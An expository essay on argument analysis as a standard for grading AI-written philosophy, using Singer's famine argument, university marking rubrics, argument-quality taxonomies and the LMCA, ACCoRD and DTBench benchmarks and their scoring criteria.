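# Argument analysis as the default standard for grading philosophy written by AI

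## What it means to grade philosophy, and what argument analysis is

Argument analysis is a way of reading philosophy in which the reader restates a passage as a conclusion and the reasons given for it, then asks whether the reasons are true and whether they support the conclusion. Many philosophy teachers mark essays this way, and people who test AI systems have adopted much the same practice to score philosophy written by language models (programs trained on large bodies of text to produce more of it). The argument-analysis standard grades a piece of philosophy on whether its argument can be reconstructed as valid, whether its premises are explicit, how it handles counterexamples, and how clear it is. This looks like the default standard for AI-written philosophy, although that claim needs checking rubric by rubric.

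### The grader's problem

A grader of philosophy has no answer key. A computer can often check a mathematical proof, and a laboratory can test whether a chemical causes cancer, but nobody can look up whether humans have free will. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call such questions conceptual, roughly meaning that nobody has realistic access to the true answer or a widely accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. Many subjects mix conceptual questions with other kinds. In voting theory, for example, whether a set of axioms contradicts itself is a mathematical question, but which properties a voting rule ought to have is a conceptual one.

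People still need scores. A developer wants to know whether this year's model reasons better than last year's. A company that trains a model on philosophical tasks needs some signal of which answers were better, and *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) points out that current training depends heavily on reliable feedback. An editor or a prize jury with a pile of AI-written essays has to choose some of them. The usual solution is to grade the reasoning rather than the conclusion, since people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree on how good an argument for it is.

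Graders who want to score texts consistently write a rubric, a list of criteria with instructions for scoring each. The instructions matter as much as the criteria. For example, the rubric for LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset of expert-rated critiques, defines "clarity" as freedom from ambiguity after careful reading, so a dense and ugly paragraph could in principle earn full marks for clarity.

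### Arguments, validity and soundness

Philosophers commonly define an argument as a collection of things that can be true or false, some of which someone offers as reasons for another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument* uses this definition. The reasons are the premises, and the claim they support is the conclusion.

An argument has logical validity when its conclusion must be true if its premises are. Nothing in this definition requires the premises to be true. "All philosophers are Greek; Kant was a philosopher; so Kant was Greek" is valid, and its conclusion is false because one of its premises is. A valid argument whose premises are also true is sound, and a sound argument cannot have a false conclusion. (In everyday speech people call any sensible point "valid", which is a much looser thing.)

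An invalid argument can look valid. *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer 1972) examines one. Peter Singer was writing in November 1971, when some nine million refugees from East Bengal lacked food, shelter and medical care, and he imagined a donor reasoning as follows. If everyone in comfortable circumstances gave £5, the relief fund would have enough. Nobody has a reason to give more than others in the same position. So nobody in that position has to give more than £5. Singer grants both premises, but the first describes what would happen if everyone gave, and the conclusion drops that condition. The premises show only that nobody would have to give more than £5 if everyone else gave £5, and the donor knows that most people will not.

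### Singer's argument, step by step

Singer's own argument in the same paper is one of the best known in modern ethics, and it is a good example because philosophers have examined every step of it. He begins by assuming that it is bad when people suffer and die from lack of basic necessities. He then states a principle in two versions. The strong version says we ought to prevent something bad whenever we can do so without sacrificing anything of "comparable moral importance". The qualified version, which he says is all he needs, requires us to prevent only very bad things, and only when we can do so without sacrificing anything "morally significant". To support it, he describes a man who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning. The man ought to wade in, since muddying his clothes matters little compared with the child's life. The principle makes no allowance for distance or for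 the number of other people who could help, so it also applies to people suffering in Bengal.

Singer does not number his premises. A reader who does it for him is producing a reconstruction: the passage restated as numbered premises and a conclusion, with the missing pieces supplied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* describes the same work under the name of standardizing. The reader throws out digressions, turns rhetorical questions into statements, and writes in whatever the argument relies on without saying so. Singer's argument, in its qualified version, comes out roughly like this:

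1. It is very bad when people suffer and die for want of food, shelter or medical care.
2. If we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything morally significant, we ought to do so.
3. (Unstated.) People are suffering and dying in this way now, and those of us who buy luxuries could prevent some of it, without giving up anything morally significant, by sending the money to aid agencies.
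4. Therefore, we ought to send the money to aid agencies.

Line 3 is an unstated premise, a claim that the argument needs but its writer does not list. Singer believes it, since he describes the famine at length and remarks that old clothes would serve as well as new ones, but he never states it as a step. Luczak (2025), in *Rethinking Singer*, supplies it as two separate premises, and Chappell and Meissner (2023), in their *Study Guide* to the paper, label their version an extrapolation. Writing the premise out lets readers object to it, for example because some aid agencies waste the money. In a 2019 restatement, Singer narrowed the claim to *effective* agencies, presumably, as Luczak suggests, to meet that objection.

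Luczak thinks Singer's argument is invalid, although many philosophers, including some who reject it, have called it valid. The rescue principle in line 2 obliges us to prevent the suffering, but a person could do that without donating anything, by going to help directly or campaigning for a better foreign policy. Luczak's repair adds the premises that we ought to help in the most effective way and that certain agencies are the most effective. The argument then seems valid, but the first of these premises leans towards utilitarianism (the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall), whereas Singer wanted premises that people of any moral outlook could accept. It would also override commitments, such as to political reform, that some people build their lives around. Chappell and Meissner avoid this premise by weakening the conclusion to say that we ought to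 send the money *rather than* spend it on trivial purchases, which leaves room for some other course that is better than both. Their repair looks better, since the comparison is still enough to condemn the way most affluent people spend.

The rescue principle is a general claim, so a single case where it gives the wrong answer, real or imagined, refutes it. Such a case is called a counterexample. Timmerman (2015) proposes one in *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown*. Hackers are taking $200 from Lisa's bank account every five minutes and will continue until she reaches the bank in person. On the way she finds hundreds of shallow ponds, each with a drowning child in it. Each rescue takes about five minutes, so it costs her about $200, and the children she hasn't rescued drown once she enters the bank. This happens every day for the rest of her life. No single loss of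 $200 is comparable to a child's life, so Singer's principle requires Lisa to keep rescuing children until she has little left beyond bare necessities, and to start again the next day. Timmerman thinks she is morally permitted to stop the hackers early and spend an evening at the theatre at least once in the next eighty years. If he is right, the principle is false.

Timmerman was aiming at the strong version. But the qualified one runs into the same difficulty if a reader applies it one rescue at a time, because $200 is a small loss on each occasion. Chappell and Meissner make the point with time: one second of life is trivial to give up, and a person who gives up enough of them has given up a life. They repair the principle by changing what the reader counts:

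2*. If we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything morally significant, *counting the whole pattern of sacrifices to which this one belongs*, we ought to do so.

Under the new principle, the man at the pond must still wade in, and Lisa may spend her evening at the theatre. The premise about aid agencies needs the same amendment, which weakens the conclusion. People may keep a good deal of time and money for the projects that matter most to them, though they still owe far more than almost anyone gives. The new principle is also vaguer than the old one, since it has no rule for when small sacrifices add up to a significant one.

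A defender of the original principle could instead reject the counterexample. Singer distrusts intuitive reactions to particular cases, and he might hold that Lisa must keep going. Timmerman replies that the pond case relies on the same kind of reaction, so anyone who discards the verdict on Lisa must also discard the verdict on the pond. This reply works against a reader who believes the principle because of the pond, but it is much weaker against someone who finds the principle obvious on its own. Timmerman concedes in a note that Singer is probably such a person. Two competent graders could therefore agree on every line of the reconstruction and still disagree about whether the counterexample succeeds.

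### The four demands

Grading a text by the argument-analysis standard means checking whether a reader can reconstruct it as a valid argument, whether its premises are explicit, whether its general claims survive counterexamples, and whether it is clear.

Reconstructing an argument calls for the principle of charity, which favours the interpretation that makes the argument most credible. This often means adding the weakest premise that will connect the stated ones to the conclusion. How far to go is disputed. Textbooks commonly urge the reader to make the argument as rational as possible, while *A New Approach to Charity* defends a more moderate approach. Graders have their own reason for moderation, since each premise they supply is work the writer left undone. An essay that holds up only after an expert has repaired it should presumably score lower than one that needed no repair.

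An argument can also be good without being valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) separates deductive arguments, which are meant to be valid, from those that only make a conclusion more likely, by generalising from observed cases, inferring the best explanation of some facts, or arguing by analogy. Singer's numbered argument is deductive, but its central principle is supported by an inference to the best explanation. We think the man must save the child from the pond, and the rescue principle is supposed to be the best explanation of why. Timmerman's main objection is that it is not. A grader who checked only whether the conclusion follows from the premises would miss the inference from the pond case, which gives the argument most of its persuasive force.

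Argument analysis requires explicit premises because the unstated premise is often the doubtful one. In 2001 the American vice-president, Dick Cheney, argued that someone who enters the United States illegally is not a lawful combatant and so does not deserve treatment as a prisoner of war. This argument depends on the unstated premise that only lawful combatants deserve such treatment, which an opponent would want to challenge first. Singer, by contrast, promised near the beginning of his paper to make his assumptions explicit, so that anyone who accepted them would have to deal with the conclusion.

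An argument can survive a counterexample if the writer shows that the case falls outside the claim, gives reasons for accepting the odd verdict, or repairs the claim, as Chappell and Meissner do. A repair has to leave a conclusion worth having. If the amended principle had required nothing beyond rescuing children from ponds, it would no longer have supported Singer's conclusion about famine.

The other demands on an argument depend on clarity. In Singer's argument, for example, the truth of line 3 depends on what "morally significant" means. If every small pleasure is morally significant because it counts for something, then giving up a new coat is a significant sacrifice and line 3 is false. If only weighty interests are morally significant, line 3 is hard to deny. Chappell and Meissner argue that Singer must mean weighty interests. A reader can't test the claim without first settling what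 the phrase means, and a writer who shifts between the two senses can seem to prove more than the argument supports.

These demands fit naturally with analytic philosophy, the dominant tradition in English-speaking departments, which values clarity and explicit argument. But the tradition and the standard differ, since much analytic work builds theories or models without trying to refute anyone. A philosopher who models beliefs as exact probabilities already knows that no one has such beliefs, so pointing to a person who lacks them is a weak counterexample. Readers judge the model by what it explains and how simply. The labels for other kinds of philosophy are even looser. "Continental" covers many practices, and Jürgen Habermas, who is usually classed as continental, writes of the "unforced force of the better argument". "Non-Western" covers most of the world, including the Mohists of ancient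 China, who closely studied arguments by analogy, and the Nyāya philosophers of India, who wrote on the rules of right reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Argument and Argumentation*, argument is prominent in most influential traditions, if not all of them.

### Logical validity and test validity

Graders need to distinguish logical validity, which is a property of arguments, from test validity, which is a property of scores. A score has test validity when it measures what people say it measures. An examiner could mark the logical validity of a hundred essays without a mistake and still be wrong to call the marks a measure of philosophical ability, because that ability also includes finding a question worth asking.

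Critical-thinking tests show the difficulty on a larger scale. What counts as good arguing in real life is open-ended and depends on context, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that standardized tests, which are typically multiple-choice, have trouble capturing it. Its example is the California Critical Thinking Test, which reflects a narrow list of skills and so tends to oversimplify what good argument takes.

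Agreement among graders doesn't show that they are grading well. Inter-rater agreement is how closely the scores that independent graders give to the same texts match, and it is worth having because a score that depends on who did the grading is not much use. But two examiners who both favor numbered premises will agree closely, and their scores may measure only the numbering. The same caution applies to machine graders. Cooper and colleagues explain that a model with a perfect LMCA score would have reproduced the human ratings exactly, which is evidence of good judgment only to the extent that the human ratings were good.

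## How course and journal criteria became tests for AI

Philosophy departments were marking arguments long before anyone tested a language model, and some publish their marking schemes. These schemes are similar enough to the criteria in today's AI tests to suggest that the criteria developed from them. Little documentary evidence connects the two, though, and some of the similarity may only mean that markers and AI researchers faced the same problem and solved it in the same way.

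### What departments give marks for

An instructor at the University of Washington splits 100 points evenly between presentation and substance. For presentation, up to 15 points go to the opening paragraph, 10 each to style, to defining terms, and to spelling and grammar, and 5 to citations. For substance, 25 points go to reconstructing a philosopher's argument and 25 to raising an objection to it. A reconstruction gets full marks if it states the premises and conclusion, adds any implicit premises needed to make the argument valid or at least inductively strong (so that the premises make the conclusion probable), and shows which premises are implicit. The student must also say whether the objection attacks a premise or an inference. Students get no points for originality and lose points for metaphors they don't restate literally. Another University of Washington grading scheme, on the same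 website, gives up to 10 extra points for a new example or analogy.

Maralee Harrell's *Grading According to a Rubric* (2005) describes how she developed a rubric at Carnegie Mellon University. Students had complained that marking was subjective, so she first tried a grid of categories and points. When they asked what she meant by a "well-developed argument", she began to wonder whether she knew. The fuller rubric she then wrote describes excellent, good, weak and unacceptable work on each criterion. For an essay on whether Neo in *The Matrix* knows anything, she allots 45 of 100 points to the argument: 5 for the thesis, 15 for clearly stated premises, 15 for how well they support the thesis, and 10 for dealing with counter-arguments. Another 40 points go to things like understanding the text and choosing good examples, and 15 go to style. An invalid argument can still count as excellent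 if its premises make the thesis likely. The full rubric also has a row for an original thesis, but Harrell drops it for this essay because the question fixes what the thesis must be about.

Other departments describe the argument less exactly and differ widely on originality. The University at Buffalo's *Undergraduate Grading Rubrics* cover a paper's thesis, organization, use of sources, argument and mechanics. Under these rubrics, the best arguments give strong reasons for the key claims and deal with counterarguments, but the wording doesn't include validity or listed premises. Novelty appears only in the description of an exemplary thesis. Under the *Rubric for philosophy courses at APU-SAS*, an A requires objections, replies and objections to the replies. The grade above it also requires originality, such as applying a familiar argument in a new domain.

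The University of Arizona's *Standards for Grading Philosophy Papers* define a B as competent but not exceptional work. To earn one, a student must argue coherently for a clear position, consider significant objections and reply to them. These requirements make up a large part of the argument-analysis standard, and Arizona treats them as the baseline for competent work. Bowling Green State University's draft *Proposed Graduate Paper Rubric* includes a line for papers free of invalid inferences, on a scale that goes up to very good professional work.

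### Writing guides, and whom they are for

Writing guides set the same expectations for students. The education network Achieving the Dream reprints one widely used guide, Jim Pryor's *Guidelines on Writing a Philosophy Paper*, in its course library. Pryor grades on how well students understand the issues, how good their arguments are, and how clearly they write. He tells them to imagine a reader who is lazy, stupid and mean, and by "mean" he means that the reader will take any ambiguous sentence in its less plausible sense. This is the opposite of the principle of charity, which philosophers apply to the texts they study. Students who write for such a reader make their meaning clear enough that the marker doesn't have to work it out for them.

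Pryor also reassures students that he and his fellow graders may disagree about the correct conclusion but will have no trouble agreeing about how well a paper argues for its conclusion. He gives no evidence for this. People who build AI tests now rely on almost the same claim.

The author of George Washington University's *A Guide to Writing Philosophy Papers* names the tradition behind the advice, which is unusual. The author trained in the analytic tradition, says that the guidelines reflect this, and warns that they might "seriously misrepresent" philosophical writing as continental philosophers understand it. The guide also explains why philosophers spend more effort on whether premises support a conclusion than on whether the premises are true. The best-known arguments start from premises that almost everyone accepts. Philosophers study logic, which can assess support but not the truth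 of a starting premise. And many premises rest on observation or experiment, for which philosophers have no special training. All three reasons suit a grader without an answer key, who can check an inference at a desk. (Professional journals give weaker evidence of the same habits: according to *Arguments*, a page from a statistical study of philosophy articles, the word "argument" became far more common over the years while "premise" and "conclusion" did not.)

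The guides restrict the forms students may use. Pryor doesn't let students write dialogues or stories, although he assigns some as reading and thinks they can be very effective. He objects that they are extremely hard to do well and tempt writers to be imprecise and use unclear metaphors. The George Washington guide notes that the philosophical canon includes dialogues, confessions, meditations and collections of aphorisms, but calls most of these forms inappropriate for a novice. Harrell's teaching assistants feared that her rubric would make papers mechanical. She answered that many students may need to write mechanically at first, because they have to master the basics before they can be creative.

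These reasons apply to learners. A teacher can sensibly forbid a first-year student to write dialogues and still hope to read a good one from that student five years later. A language model isn't a student, so a developer who uses the same criteria to measure how good a model is at philosophy needs another reason to exclude the forms that the teacher postponed. There may be one, such as the difficulty of scoring dialogues consistently, but the writing guides don't give it.

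Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education, made a broader complaint about a rubric he otherwise admired. He said it covered only argumentation, and he wanted it to consider other types of reasoning, such as explanation, extrapolation, and comparing and contrasting. The rubric was almost certainly Micah T. Lewin's, which the philosophy news site Daily Nous posted in May 2017. Hendricks recommends it to teaching assistants at the University of British Columbia in *Grading rubrics in philosophy*. Downes's complaint applies to some schemes more than others. Harrell gives 10 points for accurate accounts of the text and the problem and 20 for analysis and synthesis. But an essay that explained very well how two theories of justice differ, and defended neither, would lose most of the 45 points she gives to argument. Hendricks worries instead that scoring each criterion separately can miss how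 the parts of an essay work together.

### What computer scientists took from logic and rhetoric

Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, took another route to studying argument quality. *Let's discuss! Quality Dimensions and Annotated Datasets for Computational Argument Quality Assessment* (Ivanova, Huber and Niklaus, 2024) surveys 211 publications and 32 datasets. Some early work aimed to score student essays automatically. These systems gave each essay a single overall score, so Isaac Persing, Vincent Ng and colleagues began scoring separate qualities, starting with organization in 2010, then thesis clarity, and argument strength in 2015. Other researchers studied which arguments readers found convincing in online debates. Most of these researchers relied on intuition about what they were measuring.

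In 2017 Henning Wachsmuth and colleagues organized the field with a taxonomy based on three dimensions that the philosopher J. Anthony Blair had set out in 2011. As Ivanova and colleagues describe it, the logical dimension covers whether an argument's premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient for it. The dialectical dimension covers whether the audience would accept the argumentation, whether it bears on the issue, and whether it withstands counter-arguments. The rhetorical dimension covers persuasion, including the author's credibility, emotional appeal, style, appropriate language and arrangement.

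The taxonomy only partly overlaps with the argument-analysis standard. Its logical criteria are looser than validity, since premises can be sufficient for a conclusion without guaranteeing it, and no criterion requires a writer to state every premise. Counterexamples fit under dialectic. Clarity falls under rhetoric as a matter of style, whereas philosophy markers treat it as a condition for judging an argument at all. The rhetorical dimension also rewards things that a philosophy marker would ignore or distrust. For example, Singer's drowning child would get some credit for its emotional pull, but under the argument-analysis standard it matters only as support for a principle.

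The survey includes a 2021 study in which Dorton and colleagues tested arguments laid out on Stephen Toulmin's model, where the writer states the claim, the grounds for it and the "warrant" that connects the two. Readers found these arguments less clear, less urgent and much less agreeable. A warrant is roughly an unstated premise written out, so the study counts against one of the four demands if the aim is to move readers. It counts much less if the aim is to let them check the reasoning. The loss of clarity is still a problem for the standard, because markers usually assume that writing with explicit premises is also clearer.

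### Why the builders of AI tests grade arguments

Cooper and colleagues built their tests because they hope AI systems will help people manage the risks of advanced AI. They think a good deal depends on how early the systems can do this relative to when they acquire dangerous capabilities. Much of the work, such as deciding how to govern and align AI, depends on conceptual questions, and models are typically worse at tasks whose results nobody can check. The group cites a 2026 report in which METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, said that AI agents showed much worse judgment than human experts but seemed exceptionally strong wherever progress was easy to verify. Developers have to measure this judgment before they can improve it, and the group does so mainly by testing how well models judge arguments.

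In their paper on the LMCA dataset, Cooper and colleagues base this approach on two theses. The first is that people can evaluate arguments on conceptual topics, and that this is less contentious than evaluating conclusions. They add that it gets easier when the evaluator knows the existing arguments and theories, and that judging one feature, such as how central an objection is, can be easier than judging the whole. The second thesis is that evaluating arguments helps people make progress on the conclusions.

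In their example, Alice proposes utilitarianism as a moral theory, and Bob could reply in two ways. He could use trolley cases to attack the idea that only consequences matter. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push a man into its path to save the five. Or Bob could object that utilitarianism handles infinite quantities poorly. If the universe already contains infinitely many happy lives, adding one more seems to leave the total unchanged.

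Cooper and colleagues think that a reader can judge the two objections to Alice, one from infinity and one from trolley cases, without deciding whether utilitarianism is true. Both are sensible if Alice hasn't dealt with them. The objection from infinity becomes nearly irrelevant if she has limited her claim to finite worlds, and a bare appeal to trolley cases becomes weak if she has already addressed the theory's counterintuitive verdicts. The trolley objection challenges the theory more directly, but the objection from infinity is easier to make airtight because the trolley objection will always depend on intuition.

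The example works well for judging one feature at a time. To give a single grade, someone also has to decide how much weight to give a central but contestable objection relative to a solid but peripheral one, and the facts about the two objections don't settle that. A rubric settles it with instructions to graders, as the LMCA rubric does.

The support for the theses is modest. Cooper and colleagues concede that the first is hard to justify in theory and appeal to experience. They note that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet opponents often agree on which arguments are important, and textbooks mainly teach arguments. But opponents can agree that an argument is important and still disagree about how good it is. For example, physicalists and dualists both teach the thought experiment about a colour scientist who has lived in a black-and-white room and sees red for the first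 time, but they disagree about whether it refutes physicalism. How closely independent raters' scores match is better evidence, and the LMCA team collected some. For the second thesis, they observe that people typically reach philosophical conclusions by constructing and considering arguments. This supports the thesis only weakly, because people also construct arguments for conclusions they already hold.

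### Two tests that avoid rating arguments

The same group built two tests that don't require anyone to judge the quality of an argument. ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) measures whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. The tester asks one copy of a model for the probability of a claim and another copy for the probability of that claim *and* a further one. The second probability should not be higher than the first. If a model gives 30% to "some AI systems are conscious" and 40% to "some AI systems are conscious and deserve legal rights", its answers are inconsistent, whether or not any AI system is conscious. Other items ask the model to rank options by preference. Models generated nearly 14,000 consistency constraints of 18 types, and an automated pipeline checked them. Cooper and colleagues then checked and approved 567 by hand, and only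 those count towards a model's score.

A consistent model can still be wrong. For example, a model that gave 50% to both claims would pass the check above without having thought about either. The group says only that inconsistency is a reason to distrust a model's reasoning. That is correct, but it leaves open how much a good ACCoRD score should count in a model's favor.

DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark) has an answer key. It consists of handwritten multiple-choice questions, most of them by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld, about problems in which someone can predict an agent's choice or the agent deals with copies of itself. These problems are modeled on Newcomb's problem, in which you can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box that holds a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it foresaw that you would take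 that box alone. Philosophers have never agreed on the right choice, so DTBench doesn't score it. A second expert, Emery Cooper, confirmed the answers to the 407 scored questions. Another 130 questions record a model's attitudes on contested matters such as Newcomb's problem.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) includes sample questions from a closely related set that show the difference between testing ability and testing attitude. In one that tests ability, the question is whether Alice should buy and wear a sleep mask before playing a version of the game with transparent boxes. To answer, the model has to work out how not seeing the boxes would affect her choice and therefore the prediction. In one that tests attitude, the question is whether an agent should cooperate with an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever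 the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. DTBench thus gets its answer key by leaving out the questions that are conceptual in the full sense. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, reports that random guessing gets 40% of the scored questions right.

The Conceptual Reasoning Index is a weighted average of scores on LMCA (60%), ACCoRD (20%) and DTBench (20%). On each test, random guessing scores 0 and the maximum is 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate that ideal ratings would score only about 85 on LMCA, because the human ratings are noisy. A perfect model should score 100 or close to it on the other two tests, so the highest achievable index score is about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

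LMCA probably matters more than one would expect from its 60% weight in the index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already answers 98% of DTBench questions correctly, so DTBench can do little to separate the strongest models. LMCA and ACCoRD still separate them, and LMCA has three times ACCoRD's weight. The index therefore ranks leading models mostly by how well they judge arguments, though its builders plan to retire tests that stop being informative.

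### Does one standard dominate?

Other instruments measure different things, and Cooper and colleagues review several of them as related work. DebateBench pairs transcripts of competitive debates with the judges' ratings of each speech. In datasets from IBM's Project Debater, crowd workers either gave a single rating to an argument of one or two sentences or chose between two such arguments. Ivanova and colleagues note that some of these workers had to say whether they would recommend the argument for use in a speech. Persuasion studies measure whether text written by a model changes the minds of non-experts. The LSAT, the American law school admission test, is closer to philosophy, since some of its questions require test takers to identify what a text assumes or what would refute it. Tests such as MoReBench, which marks moral reasoning against checklists, are harder to place.

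| Instrument | What is graded | Criteria | Who wrote them | Fit with the four demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Washington scheme | Student papers | Reconstruction, objection, presentation | A philosophy instructor | All four, with objections in place of counterexamples |
| Harrell's rubric | Student papers | Thesis, premises, support, counter-arguments, understanding, style | A philosopher | All four |
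| University at Buffalo rubrics | Student papers | Thesis, organization, sources, argument, mechanics | The department | Partly: clarity and counterarguments |
| *Rubric for philosophy courses at APU-SAS* | Student essays | Knowledge, thesis, argument, presentation | Philosophy teachers | Partly: clarity and objections |
| Pryor's guide | Student papers | Understanding, good arguments, clear writing | A philosopher | Mostly, without a test of validity |
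| Wachsmuth taxonomy | Arguments in general | Logic, dialectic, rhetoric | Computer scientists, using a philosopher's scheme | Partly, with emotional appeal added |
| LMCA | Critiques of a position | Seven ratings, among them centrality, strength and clarity | Conceptual researchers | Partly: clarity and power to refute |
| LSAT questions | Multiple-choice answers | Answer key on assumptions and refutations | Test writers | Partly: unstated premises and refutation |
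| ACCoRD | Probabilities and preferences | Logical consistency | Models, then conceptual researchers | No: nobody grades an argument |
| DTBench | Multiple-choice answers | Answer key | A decision theorist | No: nobody grades an argument |
| DebateBench | Speeches in competitive debates | Judges' ratings | Debate judges | No explicit match |
| Project Debater datasets | Arguments of one or two sentences | One rating, or a choice between two | AI researchers, with crowd workers as raters | No |
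| Persuasion studies | Persuasive texts | Whether non-experts change their minds | AI researchers | No |

Only two of the thirteen instruments cover all four demands, and both come from classrooms. Nearly all the instruments meant for grading philosophical argument cover clarity and the handling of objections, but far fewer cover validity or explicit premises. Surprisingly, raters using LMCA, the best-developed AI test of philosophical reasoning here, give no separate score for whether a critique is valid or states its premises. A critique that leaves a premise unstated can still get full marks if it refutes its target and the rater can tell what it means.

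A weaker version of the claim holds up. People who grade philosophy by its text mostly grade the argument, and they mostly reward clear statement and successful objection. The full argument-analysis standard is the strictest form of that practice, and few instruments apply all of it. Most instruments that don't fit measure persuasion or debating skill, or don't grade arguments at all, so they are hardly rival standards for philosophical quality. An instrument that scored philosophy for the depth of its question or the strangeness of its vision would be a rival. None of the thirteen does that, although some course schemes give credit for originality.

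### Where the resemblance comes from

Some of the borrowing is documented. Philosophy teachers copy one another, and Pryor's acknowledgements show that he built his guide partly from colleagues' handouts and other people's websites. Carnegie Mellon's teaching centre distributes Harrell's rubric under the title *Paper Grading Rubric*, and Hendricks links to it. Harrell also drew on a source outside philosophy, Bloom's taxonomy, an educational classification of thinking skills that runs from remembering to creating. Computer scientists took Blair's three dimensions from philosophy. AI tests have also spread to other AI research. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid gambles with money and other resources, then used the existing tests LMCA and DTBench to check how the training had affected the models' reasoning.

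LMCA's builders worked with student philosophy, since 41 of the dataset's positions came from volunteers' philosophy coursework. But their paper cites neither a marking scheme nor Wachsmuth, so any claim that LMCA descends from the essay rubric, or from analytic philosophy more generally, is an inference from resemblance.

The criteria may also be alike because the people who wrote them faced the same problem. Harrell needed criteria that students would recognize as fair, Pryor needed several graders to agree on papers whose conclusions they disputed, and the LMCA team needed ratings that different experts would reproduce. All of them had to produce defensible scores without an answer key, and grading the argument is an obvious way to do that, whatever tradition the grader comes from. Downes's remark that the philosophy rubric would serve very well for most essays in other subjects fits this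 explanation, since criteria that suit essays in general needn't have come from philosophy. Shared training and a shared problem could both have contributed, and the likeness between the criteria can't show how much each did. Ratings of the same texts by people trained in other traditions would be more informative, because those raters should tend to give similar scores if the shared problem explains the likeness, but not if shared training does.

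## Rating critiques by hand: the LMCA rubric, a worked score and the agreement between raters

Pryor told his students that graders who disagree about a conclusion can still agree about how well a paper argues for it. He gave no evidence, but the LMCA team has some, because several of its members rated the same texts separately and compared their scores. Each item in the dataset pairs a position, which makes a claim or argument, with a critique, which tries to refute it. The rater reads both but scores only the critique, giving it seven numbers between 0 and 1.

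### Where the texts come from

LMCA has grown since the 2025 paper by Cooper and colleagues, which covers 951 rated critiques of 442 positions. The version they released in August 2026 has 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. The procedure, examples and agreement figures below come from the paper.

The positions cover AI safety, decision theory, ethics, the philosophy of mind, politics and other subjects. The team adapted 168 from books and took 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums. Models wrote most of the text of another 68, the team wrote 27 by hand, and 28 come from other datasets, including 18 from DebateBench's debate transcripts. Most of the rest are student coursework.

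Models also wrote 478 of the 951 critiques. The team had models produce a large number of critiques, then scored them with its best model judges (language models that grade texts in place of a human). It kept critiques on which the judges disagreed, along with some that the judges rated highly, rightly or wrongly. Team members then chose among these by hand for variety and interest. As a result, the dataset has many items that were hard for the models of the time. Nobody selected items for being hard for humans, so the gap between human and model raters is probably wider than it would be on critiques picked at random.

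Model-written critiques in the dataset are mostly weak, and the team's long critiques are almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could rate critiques well just by picking up on such differences in style. The human raters don't see where a critique came from, but they can often tell when a model wrote it, so they could use the same shortcut.

Rating a short position and critique takes about 5 to 15 minutes. When two raters differ widely, they discuss the item, and a rater who has overlooked something can add a new rating with a note explaining why. The original rating stays in the dataset. Emery Cooper, who rated nearly everything, also rechecked the ratings where she differed most from the strongest model judges. This is a sensible way to find slips, but it misses any mistake that she and the models both made.

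### The seven ratings

| Rating | What the rater judges | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | What the position would lose if the claims under attack were false | Nothing | It would be meaningfully weaker | It would collapse |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes the claims it attacks | Not at all | It substantially weakens them | Completely |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true | None of it | Half | All of it |
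| Clarity | How well a reader who makes an effort can pin down the meaning | Hardly at all | The general direction is clear, but much is vague | Well |
| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing to the argument | None | About half | All of it |
| Single issue | Whether the critique sticks to one point | Several independent points | In between | One point |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered | It poses no real problem, or makes no sense | It poses a significant problem, or refutes the position but has other major faults | It refutes the position and is otherwise of high quality |

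A high dead weight score is bad. The single-issue rating doesn't measure quality, since a critique with three good objections would score 0 on it.

Centrality and strength are meant to work like changes in probability. Suppose a position holds that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either would establish Z, so Z has a 75% chance. A critique that shows X to be false lowers Z's chance from 75% to 50%, a drop of one third, so its centrality is about 1/3. A critique of both X and Y would have a centrality of 1. Strength is the proportion by which the critique should lower a reader's confidence in the claims it attacks. Multiplying centrality by strength gives the share of the position that the critique refutes.

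Singer's famine argument illustrates why a rater needs to score both strength and centrality. The argument depends on the rescue principle, so an attack on that principle has a centrality of 1, and its strength depends on how good the attack is. A proof that there were eight million refugees instead of nine would have a strength of 1 but a centrality of about 0, since eight million starving people raise the same moral question. The product of the two scores would be nearly zero.

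Only object-level arguments, which are about the matter itself and not about who believes what, count towards strength. A critique of dualism gets a strength of 0 if its only point is that most philosophers reject the view. Raters judge what a critique adds to the debate, and a dualist can't learn what is wrong with dualism from the number of philosophers who reject it, even if expert opinion is some evidence about whether it is true.

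A critic who complains only that a position "does not justify its claims" generally gets 0 from LMCA raters, and one who calls a particular claim unjustified gets little credit unless the claim is obviously suspect. Some instructors, by contrast, give marks for finding an unstated premise, such as the assumption in Dick Cheney's argument about prisoners of war that only lawful combatants deserve that status. To earn much credit under the LMCA rubric, a critic would usually also have to argue that the assumption is false.

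A critique that is 90% wrong but contains one sound objection gets the same score for strength times centrality as that objection would alone, but it loses points for correctness. Raters don't mark an objection down for being familiar, because they imagine someone who has not yet thought of any objections. The exception is a point that anyone who held the position would obviously have considered already. Cooper and colleagues call such a point "priced in", and it earns little or nothing.

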